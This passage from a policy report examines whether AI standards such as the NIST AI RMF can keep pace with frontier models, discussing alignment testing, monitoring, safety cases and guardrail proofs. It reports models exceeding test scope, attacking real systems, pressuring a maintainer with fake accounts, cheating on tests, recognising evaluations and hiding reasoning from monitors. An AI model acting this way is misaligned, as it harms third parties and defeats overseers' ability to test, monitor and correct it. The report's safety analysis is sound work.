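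If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, a committee on ISO's fastest schedule would see ten doublings instead of five. Even specialists struggle to predict the pace within a single year. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure, from a different set of tasks, was 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast.

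### Which parts of a standard age fastest?

Tests named in a standard quickly become outdated. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test built from environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, the foundation had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. If a committee had proposed 50% in March as the threshold for an exceptional system, a model would have passed it by November, before most working groups finish a draft.

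METR's own tests have run into the same problem. The organisation introduced time horizons in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A standards body that named a test in its standard would have to keep paying for replacements or depend on somebody else to do so.

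Numerical limits can age just as fast if they refer to the systems themselves. Suppose a committee had decided in March 2025 to require outside review of any model with a time horizon above eight hours, when no model came close. Eleven months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a model would have passed the limit before even an 18-month project could publish it. The limit would still be sound if eight hours is where the danger starts, but reviewers would need to be ready much sooner than the committee had expected.

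A limit on harm lasts longer. If the shop tolerates at most one leaked address in 100,000 conversations, that limit makes sense even after the shop switches to a newer model, because a leak is just as dangerous to the customer. The shop may still need a new test to show that it meets the limit.

Lists of risks become incomplete more often than wrong. A list written for chatbots that only answer questions would not include a fraudster tricking an AI agent into paying refunds. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that companies were still using those systems when agents arrived. Committees therefore have to add new risks while they are still working on the old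 ones.

Duties that concern people and procedures go out of date slowly. An organisation can name an executive who answers for AI risk, keep a record of incidents and report serious ones without knowing what next year's models will do. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the Govern function of the AI RMF consist largely of duties like these. Duties that run on a fixed schedule are the exception. An annual review may have been frequent enough when horizons doubled every seven months, but at the current rate they grow about tenfold between reviews.

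The duties that stay applicable as AI systems change also reveal the least about any particular system. A company could assign every role and report every incident it knows of, and still miss a model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking.

### Can standards bodies work faster?

ISO and IEC are trying to speed up standards work by setting deadlines and cancelling projects that miss them, so committees used to the old pace risk losing their projects. A long-time member of an ISO/IEC security committee, writing in ISO27001security, expects some standards to be less polished as a result. They also warn that national bodies could deliberately stall a project they dislike until its time runs out.

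NIST is trying to shorten the drafting of standards. Its zero drafts give a working group a fairly complete text that has already been through public comment. The first results are modest, since a standards body would still have to take the initial draft, on documentation, through its own process. Documentation is a sensible place to start because a duty to record how a system was built and tested should outlast any one system. It is also easier to agree on than how to test for alignment.

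According to ISO27001security, starting from a mature first draft can prevent vague and contentious projects, but it may also lead to fewer forward-looking standards, because proposers will favour topics on which agreement already looks likely. In AI, those topics seldom include the newest risks.

Zero drafts also don't shorten the later stages. ISO's 36-month schedule gives committees nearly two years to prepare the text for the enquiry vote, and its 24-month schedule gives them nearly one. Both schedules then allow about a year for translation, voting, resolving comments and publication. Even if NIST supplied a perfect draft, time horizons would grow about tenfold during that year at METR's current rate.

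## What does aligning an advanced system require of a framework?

Each of the four functions of the AI RMF depends on an assumption that holds for most software but is less reliable for a capable system that may be misaligned. This adds to the difficulty caused by the slow pace of standards.

### Map: can people foresee what the system will do?

Under the Map function of its framework, NIST has organisations document a system's purposes, users and settings. This works if people can foresee how the system will be used. The shop can do so for its helpdesk agent because customers bring a limited range of complaints.

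A frontier developer can't easily list a model's uses, because customers invent many of them after release. Developers could at least list the misuses they can think of, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't do so systematically. They also report uneven adoption of model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits.

Misalignment adds a harder problem, because a system can do harm while an authorised person uses it for its intended purpose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that this had happened in its own tests. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its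 actions affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

AISI had a narrow purpose, expert users and a setting it had built itself, which is about as much as Map calls for, but it still didn't foresee the attack. For a system like this, a list of uses needs to be paired with a list of what the system could do with its access if it pursued its task in ways nobody intended.

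Map is also written around deployment, whereas AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. A developer's staff may run a model on the company's own systems before any customer sees it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. If that is right, companies need to begin mapping before the product launch.

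### Measure: does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings. With most products, engineers can narrow that difference by making the test more realistic. This is harder with AI models that can recognise when they are being tested, because they may behave differently in deployment.

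On 2 December 2026, AISI published findings from its testing of models before release. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, says that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Anthropic made a narrower measurement of how often the same model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts showed such a connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43%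 of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

The 96% and the 43% measure different things. AISI counted how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and Anthropic counted how often this seems to have shaped a choice. Neither figure measures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of that effect. The effect matters more than the awareness, because a model that rarely suspects a test but exploits the occasions when it does could pass every important audit, while one that always suspects a test but acts the same regardless would be easy to evaluate. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude.

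More realistic tests would help, but they can put real systems at risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI gave agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and that in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI has since tightened that access. A sealed environment is safer, but a model may more easily recognise it as artificial.

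Models also cheat on tests. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some attempts. One model was given a cybersecurity task that a misconfiguration had made impossible, and it tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A high score can therefore mean either that a model is skilled or that it found a way around the task.

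Bad evaluation results are easier to interpret than good ones. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of a simulation, which might suggest that it would have spared real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The model's justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

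### Manage: will operators notice a failure in time?

Under the Manage function, organisations follow procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk "when it is identified". This works if operators can detect a failure and withdraw the system before it does serious damage.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Developers now commonly monitor an agent with a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes as it works), or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report of 2 December (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

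One of those properties is visible reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis with a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

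A monitor can learn less from a model's written reasoning when the model can work out more without writing it down. The written reasoning may also leave things out. Recent models are better than older ones at omitting specified content when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. In an earlier study of models continuing sabotage that was already under way, AISI found that reasoning and actions didn't match in 65% of cases for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. AISI could not explain the difference.

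Monitoring still catches a good deal of misconduct. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when its agents tried to interfere with records or monitoring, their written reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. OpenAI has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. AISI considers monitoring most useful against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. A standard that names reading a model's reasoning as its main safeguard could therefore go out of date, much as one that names a specific test does.

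Even a company that is looking for failures can find them late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company did not discover until August. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity.

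Anthropic could notify the people affected by the January incident, but by then it was about seven months too late to interrupt the model. For irreversible harm, a framework has to require controls that block an action, because a log review comes after the action.

### Govern: can people judge the evidence?

The executives who take responsibility for risk under Govern need to be able to judge the evidence they receive, or rely on someone who can.

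The number of transcripts alone makes human monitoring difficult. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who studied a break-in by an OpenAI model and concluded that people can't realistically monitor agents without the help of more AI. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

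AI also helps to produce and check the evidence. A judge model scored Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests, and Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This may well improve the work, since an AI reviewer can read far more than a person. But a reviewer built by the same company as the model being assessed, with similar training, could share the flaw it is looking for, and its approval would then add little evidence that the flaw is absent.

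A framework can require evidence that a monitor works. To estimate how many cases of cheating its monitor missed, AISI checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. Executives can understand the result of such a check even if they don't understand the monitor.

Specialists who read the same documents may reach different verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 remained "low", but disputed the company's decision on a separate autonomy threshold. Mowshowitz thinks such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them.

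### Why is there no pass mark for alignment?

The definition of alignment covers what a system does when nobody is checking, so testers have to infer behaviour they can't observe. They can infer less if the system recognises the test.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance its model has a serious hidden misalignment. An aligned model would pass the developer's test 99% of the time. A misaligned model that didn't recognise the test would pass only 10% of the time, so a pass would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 1%.

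Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test 95% of the time and then behaves perfectly. Its overall pass rate rises to 95.5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned after a pass is:

(0.10 × 0.955) / (0.10 × 0.955 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 9.7%

The developer has learned almost nothing from the pass, but a fail would raise the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 33%. A framework could therefore define what counts as failing an alignment test, such as any attempt at sabotage, well before anyone can justify a standard for passing.

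Tests can miss rare failures even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the shop's agent leaked nothing in 10,000 trial conversations, it could still leak about 30 addresses in a month of 100,000 conversations. To support its limit of one in 100,000, the shop would need roughly 300,000 trials without a leak, and those trials would have to resemble real complaints. If a single failure would be a disaster, no developer could run enough trials to show that the risk is acceptably low.

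NIST states that a failure to measure a risk doesn't imply that the system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". An organisation that can't measure alignment should therefore report the risk as unknown rather than default to low.

The gaps extend well beyond testing. In their April 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and find open problems at every stage. In planning, organisations lack mature ways to anticipate misuse. In analysis, they have to estimate likelihood and severity for systems with little history, and in evaluation they have to use those uncertain estimates to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Choosing mitigations, from filtering training data to controls on the finished system, raises further problems. The paper leaves out continuous monitoring to keep its scope manageable,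 so the full list is probably longer.

They also sort the problems by cause, which helps show who could solve them. Some persist because organisations don't apply methods that experts already accept, and a framework can help with those directly. Others arise because the safety practices of AI companies don't fit established risk management, and standards bodies could work on reconciling the two. The rest, including the missing test for alignment, stem from a lack of scientific consensus.

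The alignment principle that GovAI and OpenAI proposed to NIST in 2022 would have set a goal without providing a way to verify that developers had met it. For now, a framework can require developers to produce evidence of alignment, disclose how they obtained it and let others examine it.

### What would a safety case have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in it. This approach suits a field without an agreed test, because the developer can combine several kinds of evidence and must explain why they are enough together.

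A developer whose system may be misaligned could argue that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The developer also has to show that it has considered the right dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to this form, with eight main claims about misalignment. The table lists five of them alongside evidence or possibilities that would weaken them. Anthropic lists some of these as limitations.

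| Claim in Anthropic's report | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capabilities that change suddenly as models grow |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely | More evaluation awareness than the company believes |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Forms of it that are harder to find, or more harmful, than expected |
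| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Models that are harder to monitor |
| The company has considered enough threats | Incidents of a kind that it had not considered |

Anthropic supports the second claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. It judges that two of them show only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", yet it concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely.

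Several modest arguments can together make a strong case that a system is aligned. If four independent arguments each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, the combined factor could be close to three, or to one. A reader of a safety case should therefore ask what its arguments have in common. Experience with earlier models, for instance, is reassuring only if the company would have noticed misalignment in them.

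A safety case also has to change when the evidence does, and the record on this is encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. The company kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, although METR (2026) judged that model a substantial step above the previous version on tasks with checkable answers. Each such step weakens the argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, so the safety case has to rely more on its other arguments. "Low" is also hard to compare with a risk tolerance unless the company states what probability it means.

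### Is this just safety engineering?

A safety engineer might object that little of this is new. Engineers have long worked with parts they can't fully test, and they limit the damage a failure can do by restricting access, adding independent barriers, keeping logs and rehearsing shutdowns. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have already adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. On this view, a framework needs good engineering practice more than a theory of a model's goals.

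The summer's incidents strongly support this view. The four that Anthropic found began when a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the internet. Closing that connection would have prevented them, whatever the models were inclined to do. AISI likewise concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The shop can probably address most of its risk with ordinary engineering, by cutting off the agent's access to addresses and capping the refunds it pays.

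The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In AISI's incident, AISI had granted internet access on purpose. Customers will do the same, because an agent needs access to real systems to do much of the work they want it for.

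Engineering methods also tend to assume that failures don't adapt to the safeguards. Two valves from different makers are unlikely to fail together, but a capable agent could look for a way past several barriers at once. Security engineers are used to opponents who do this, so their methods fit better than product testing methods. But they still need to detect the intruder, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

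Ordinary engineering should come first, and a framework that neglected it in favour of alignment tests would be worse than the AI RMF. But ordinary engineering covers less of the risk as developers give more capable systems more access, and it can't establish how much access is safe.

### What should a framework ask for?

Five requirements follow for anyone who develops or tests advanced systems:

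- Evidence that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. A model's own assurances, and its good conduct in tests it can recognise, can support a safety case but shouldn't carry it. Stronger evidence includes hard limits on access, readings of a model's internal activity, and monitors that have caught known examples of misconduct.
- Coverage of use inside the company. The developer should assess a model before its own staff put it to work, and should monitor that work. Anthropic's risk report already describes a review before internal deployment.
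- Checks during training. Tests of a finished model may reveal bad behaviour without revealing where it came from. Anthropic believes that lasting progress depends on understanding how misalignment arises, and it monitors models during training as well as in use.
- Authority to stop. Somebody needs the power to halt work, along with stated conditions for resuming it. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident, committed itself to three changes, and resumed most of its testing about two months after it had reported the incident. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can use such authority over a product too.
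- Outside scrutiny, on terms that readers can see. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 without payment, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Scrutiny can help even before the outsiders begin, since Anthropic came across the transcripts that contained its fourth incident while it was gathering material for METR.

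## Should requirements be flexible or fixed?

Any of these requirements could be fixed or open-ended. A fixed requirement on the authority to stop might name an executive and a test result that obliges this person to halt work. An open-ended one might call for "appropriate" authority to halt work when risks become unacceptable. When AI capabilities grow within months, the fixed version may soon refer to the wrong test, but the open-ended version leaves the decision to people who may lose a great deal by stopping.

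*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules, on which policymakers can place each requirement separately. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The case for each side rests on several separate premises, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest.

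### The case for flexibility

Advocates of flexible requirements point to how little is known about AI risks. A fixed test makes sense when experts agree on what to measure, and they don't agree on what to measure for alignment. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If so, a detailed test written by a regulator today would probably be worse than one developers could devise by next year.

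Electrical safety is a useful contrast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on insuring AI agents, describes how the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories handled a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999. Four years was fast enough because the hazard from household wiring changed little in that time.

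However, people who can't write one test may still know enough to write other requirements. For instance, a framework can define what counts as failing an alignment test and specify who reviews the evidence and when. Schuett and colleagues would also make the principles mandatory, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise so that more specific rules can follow. They assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. A voluntary framework has the open-ended wording without the supervision, so their argument supports it much less.

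A related worry is that early mistakes are hard to undo. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the knowledge comes late because new technologies are still changing and their effects emerge only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life.

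A bad rule can become entrenched in the same way. Trout and colleagues warn that legislators could lock in a premature standard that is slow to update, easy to game or unrelated to the risk. By the time its faults were clear, companies would have built departments, contracts and audits around it.

But Collingridge's dilemma counts against waiting as much as against acting early. Each month that a framework stays vague, businesses connect more agents to their records and payments, so a later restriction will cost them more. Collingridge looked for ways to keep control possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include making decisions easier to correct, keeping other technical options open, and choosing technology that still performs acceptably when people have misjudged it. A firm rule can serve these aims. For example, a framework could require the shop to remain able to run its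 helpdesk without the AI agent. The shop could follow that rule without predicting what the next agent will do, and the rule would make every later decision about the agent easier to reverse.

Flexible wording also lets one text serve very different users. A test that suited a frontier developer would be unreasonable for a company with four employees. That is a good reason to avoid uniform requirements, but a fixed requirement can also vary, with one test for agents that issue refunds and another for agents that write software. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether its content is settled in advance. The drawback of detail is that somebody has to write a test for each case and keep them all current.

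### What did NIST prove about guardrails?

Another argument for flexibility is that attackers keep finding new methods, so no list of defences can be final. A mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, supports this. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from complying with forbidden requests. NIST announced the proof on 9 June 2026, reporting that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get around them. The proof appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May as Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

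Vassilev adapted a famous theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev's preprint of December 2025 begins with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts. A checker is a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument has five steps:

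1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
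3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some x. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x that the checker confirms.
4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If n is a million, writing it takes only 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is much shorter than n.
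5. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never confirm the statement for any x, although it is true for infinitely many.

NIST concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes the system disregard its rules. The five steps don't prove this for every policy, because the statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. If the shop's policy forbids all prompts containing the word "password", a filter that searches for the word will catch every one of them without having to prove anything about program lengths.

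In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any finite text. They prove that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output is forbidden.

An algorithm can always check whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever take a harmful action. A program could run some other calculation first and do harm only if that calculation finishes, and no algorithm can tell for every calculation whether it will finish. If a standard bans all programs that would ever take a harmful action, a guard that lets none of them through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

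Real systems limit the length of their inputs and outputs, which changes the problem. Vassilev offers a second theorem for prompts of limited length, but in one of the proof's two cases, the statement that the checker fails to confirm is false, so the failure reveals no weakness. Amer and colleagues show that a perfect guard always exists in principle once there is a length limit, because a finite list could contain every forbidden text. Nobody could compile such a list for a modern chatbot, and Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits within the limit. A perfect guard for real systems may therefore be impractical even where it is logically possible.

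Neither proof shows how often guardrails fail. A guardrail could make very few mistakes in ordinary use, although this offers less protection against someone who searches for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss each time somebody uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. If fraudsters start one in 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations, succeed in a tenth of those and take $500 each time, the shop loses at least $5,000 a month, however well its guardrail treats honest customers.

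The NIST result applies little beyond security. Vassilev uses "alignment" for a system that processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones. A model could do that perfectly and still pursue a goal that its developer didn't intend, even with no attacker involved. Vassilev also argues that there are scientific truths that no AI system will ever be able to prove, but this argument doesn't cover how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

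Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies similar reasoning to actions, such as a self-driving car's choice of path. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every action that complies with a safety policy once the actions become complex enough. The argument has the same gap as Vassilev's, because the unprovable statement combines a claim about compliance with a claim about complexity, and the complexity claim blocks the proof. Hasan still makes a useful practical suggestion, which is that each decision could come with its own proof of compliance, so nobody would have to build a verifier that recognises all safe behaviour.

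In response to the proof, NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, but following it means changing the defences, not necessarily the wording of the requirement. For example, a fixed requirement to test for new attacks every week and fix any successful ones within five days could stay the same for years.

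Amer and colleagues' conclusion favours fixed requirements in some places. They advise policymakers to stop demanding that a system "never" produce something harmful and instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. They also prefer controlling actions to judging text in advance, because a monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions. The shop, for example, can block every refund above $200, even though it can't build a perfect filter for dishonest complaints.

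### The case for fixed requirements

Supporters of fixed requirements argue that nobody can audit a vague duty. An auditor who checks whether a company used "state-of-the-art testing" must first decide what the state of the art is. Another auditor may decide differently, and the company can hire whichever is more lenient. Vague requirements are also hard for staff to apply. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, concludes that practitioners are more likely to turn requirements into lasting practice when the requirements match the actual stages and decisions of their work. Otherwise, practitioners may treat them as high-level principles with little bearing on their daily work.

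Open-ended duties can be audited to some extent. Courts decide whether people took reasonable care, and British nuclear regulators examine safety cases without a uniform pass mark. But these judgements require skilled people with access to the evidence, and Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators have little expertise or access. A fixed duty is cheaper to audit, although passing the audit may prove very little. For example, the shop could show that it ran a named test on schedule even after the test had stopped finding leaks.

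Competitive pressure is another reason to fix requirements in advance. Suppose the shop's trials find two leaked addresses in 10,000 conversations, a week before its busiest season. If the limit is one leak, the manager has to delay the launch or openly break the rule. But if the rule only requires the shop to test "appropriately", the manager can decide that one of the leaks was unrepresentative, and may sincerely believe it.

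Because NIST counts good effects as risks too, the Future of Life Institute warned in January 2022 that commercial pressure could lead companies to focus disproportionately on the good effects when documenting risk. It also thought that pressure inside organisations would discourage spending on real dangers that are hard to imagine. It asked NIST to have companies document how they weighed good effects against dangers, so that others could see what they had treated as acceptable.

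A fixed requirement resists this pressure only if the people under pressure can't change it. A company that sets its own limit can also raise it, and AI companies have revised their own policies many times. Fixed wording still helps, because outsiders can see and criticise an amendment to a published rule, but they may have no way to tell that a company has interpreted a vague rule leniently.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for flexible frameworks, because revising them depends on learning from mistakes. After a month of wrong refunds, the shop can repay its customers and tighten its rules, but there is no equivalent remedy for a release that kills thousands of people.

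The Future of Life Institute made this point in 2021 about NIST's plan for a "living document". NIST had written that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version. The phrase alarmed the institute, which considered it highly subjective. Researchers often identify a problem before they can say how often it occurs or how to fix it, so a demand for mature science could delay addressing risks that are grave but uncertain. The institute called it "especially negligent" to ignore such risks when the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic.

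At a minimum, the institute wanted NIST to tell users about possible risks, even if it could say only that those risks needed more research. It suggested rolling notices like the US Food and Drug Administration's safety communications about drugs and medical devices. It also asked NIST to avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI capability. The history of the AI RMF supports the institute's concern, since NIST left alignment out of version 1.0 and hasn't revised the text in almost four years.

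However, irreversibility makes a mistaken fixed requirement just as dangerous as a mistaken judgement. Clear wording doesn't help if a committee chooses the wrong test and a dangerous model passes it. Irreversibility does mean that somebody must decide before a release, on incomplete evidence, whether it may go ahead, but that decision can still involve judgement.

Some practices may also be unacceptable however carefully a company manages them. The Future of Life Institute suggested that NIST list such practices, drawing on the institute's own concerns, which included physical and cyber weaponry, hacking tools, AI-powered viruses, and recursive self-improvement. The institute cited a precedent from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which judged some systems so risky, even as prototypes, that a government should consider a full or partial ban. Under a ban, a company can't weigh the danger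 against its expected profit.

The institute's list also shows how hard it is to define a ban in advance. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research already, but the list doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so it's unclear whether this counts. A ban on hacking tools would run into a different problem. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders want the same ability so that they can repair the flaws. A ban is easier to justify and enforce when it covers a distinct action, such as releasing malware that spreads by itself, than when it covers a capability that also has good uses.

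### Revise constantly or stay abstract?

According to Trout and colleagues, anyone who writes a standard for AI agents faces a dilemma. AI capabilities shift significantly every few months, so specific requirements need revision just as often. The alternative, abstract requirements that refer to "best practices", gives users and auditors little guidance.

They illustrate the choice by comparing how four documents treat hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. The documents are ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF, STAR for AI (a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance) and AIUC-1 (a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company).

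| Document | Approach to hallucinations | Expected revisions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Doesn't mention them; organisations define and document their own checks on the system | Probably every five years |
| AI RMF, with its generative AI profile | Names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Has a general control for invalid outputs and points to further resources | Unknown |
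| AIUC-1 | Prescribes safeguards such as citations, and requires systems to pass outside tests | Quarterly |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company behind AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that their standard is more rigid and burdensome than the others and "something of a moving target".

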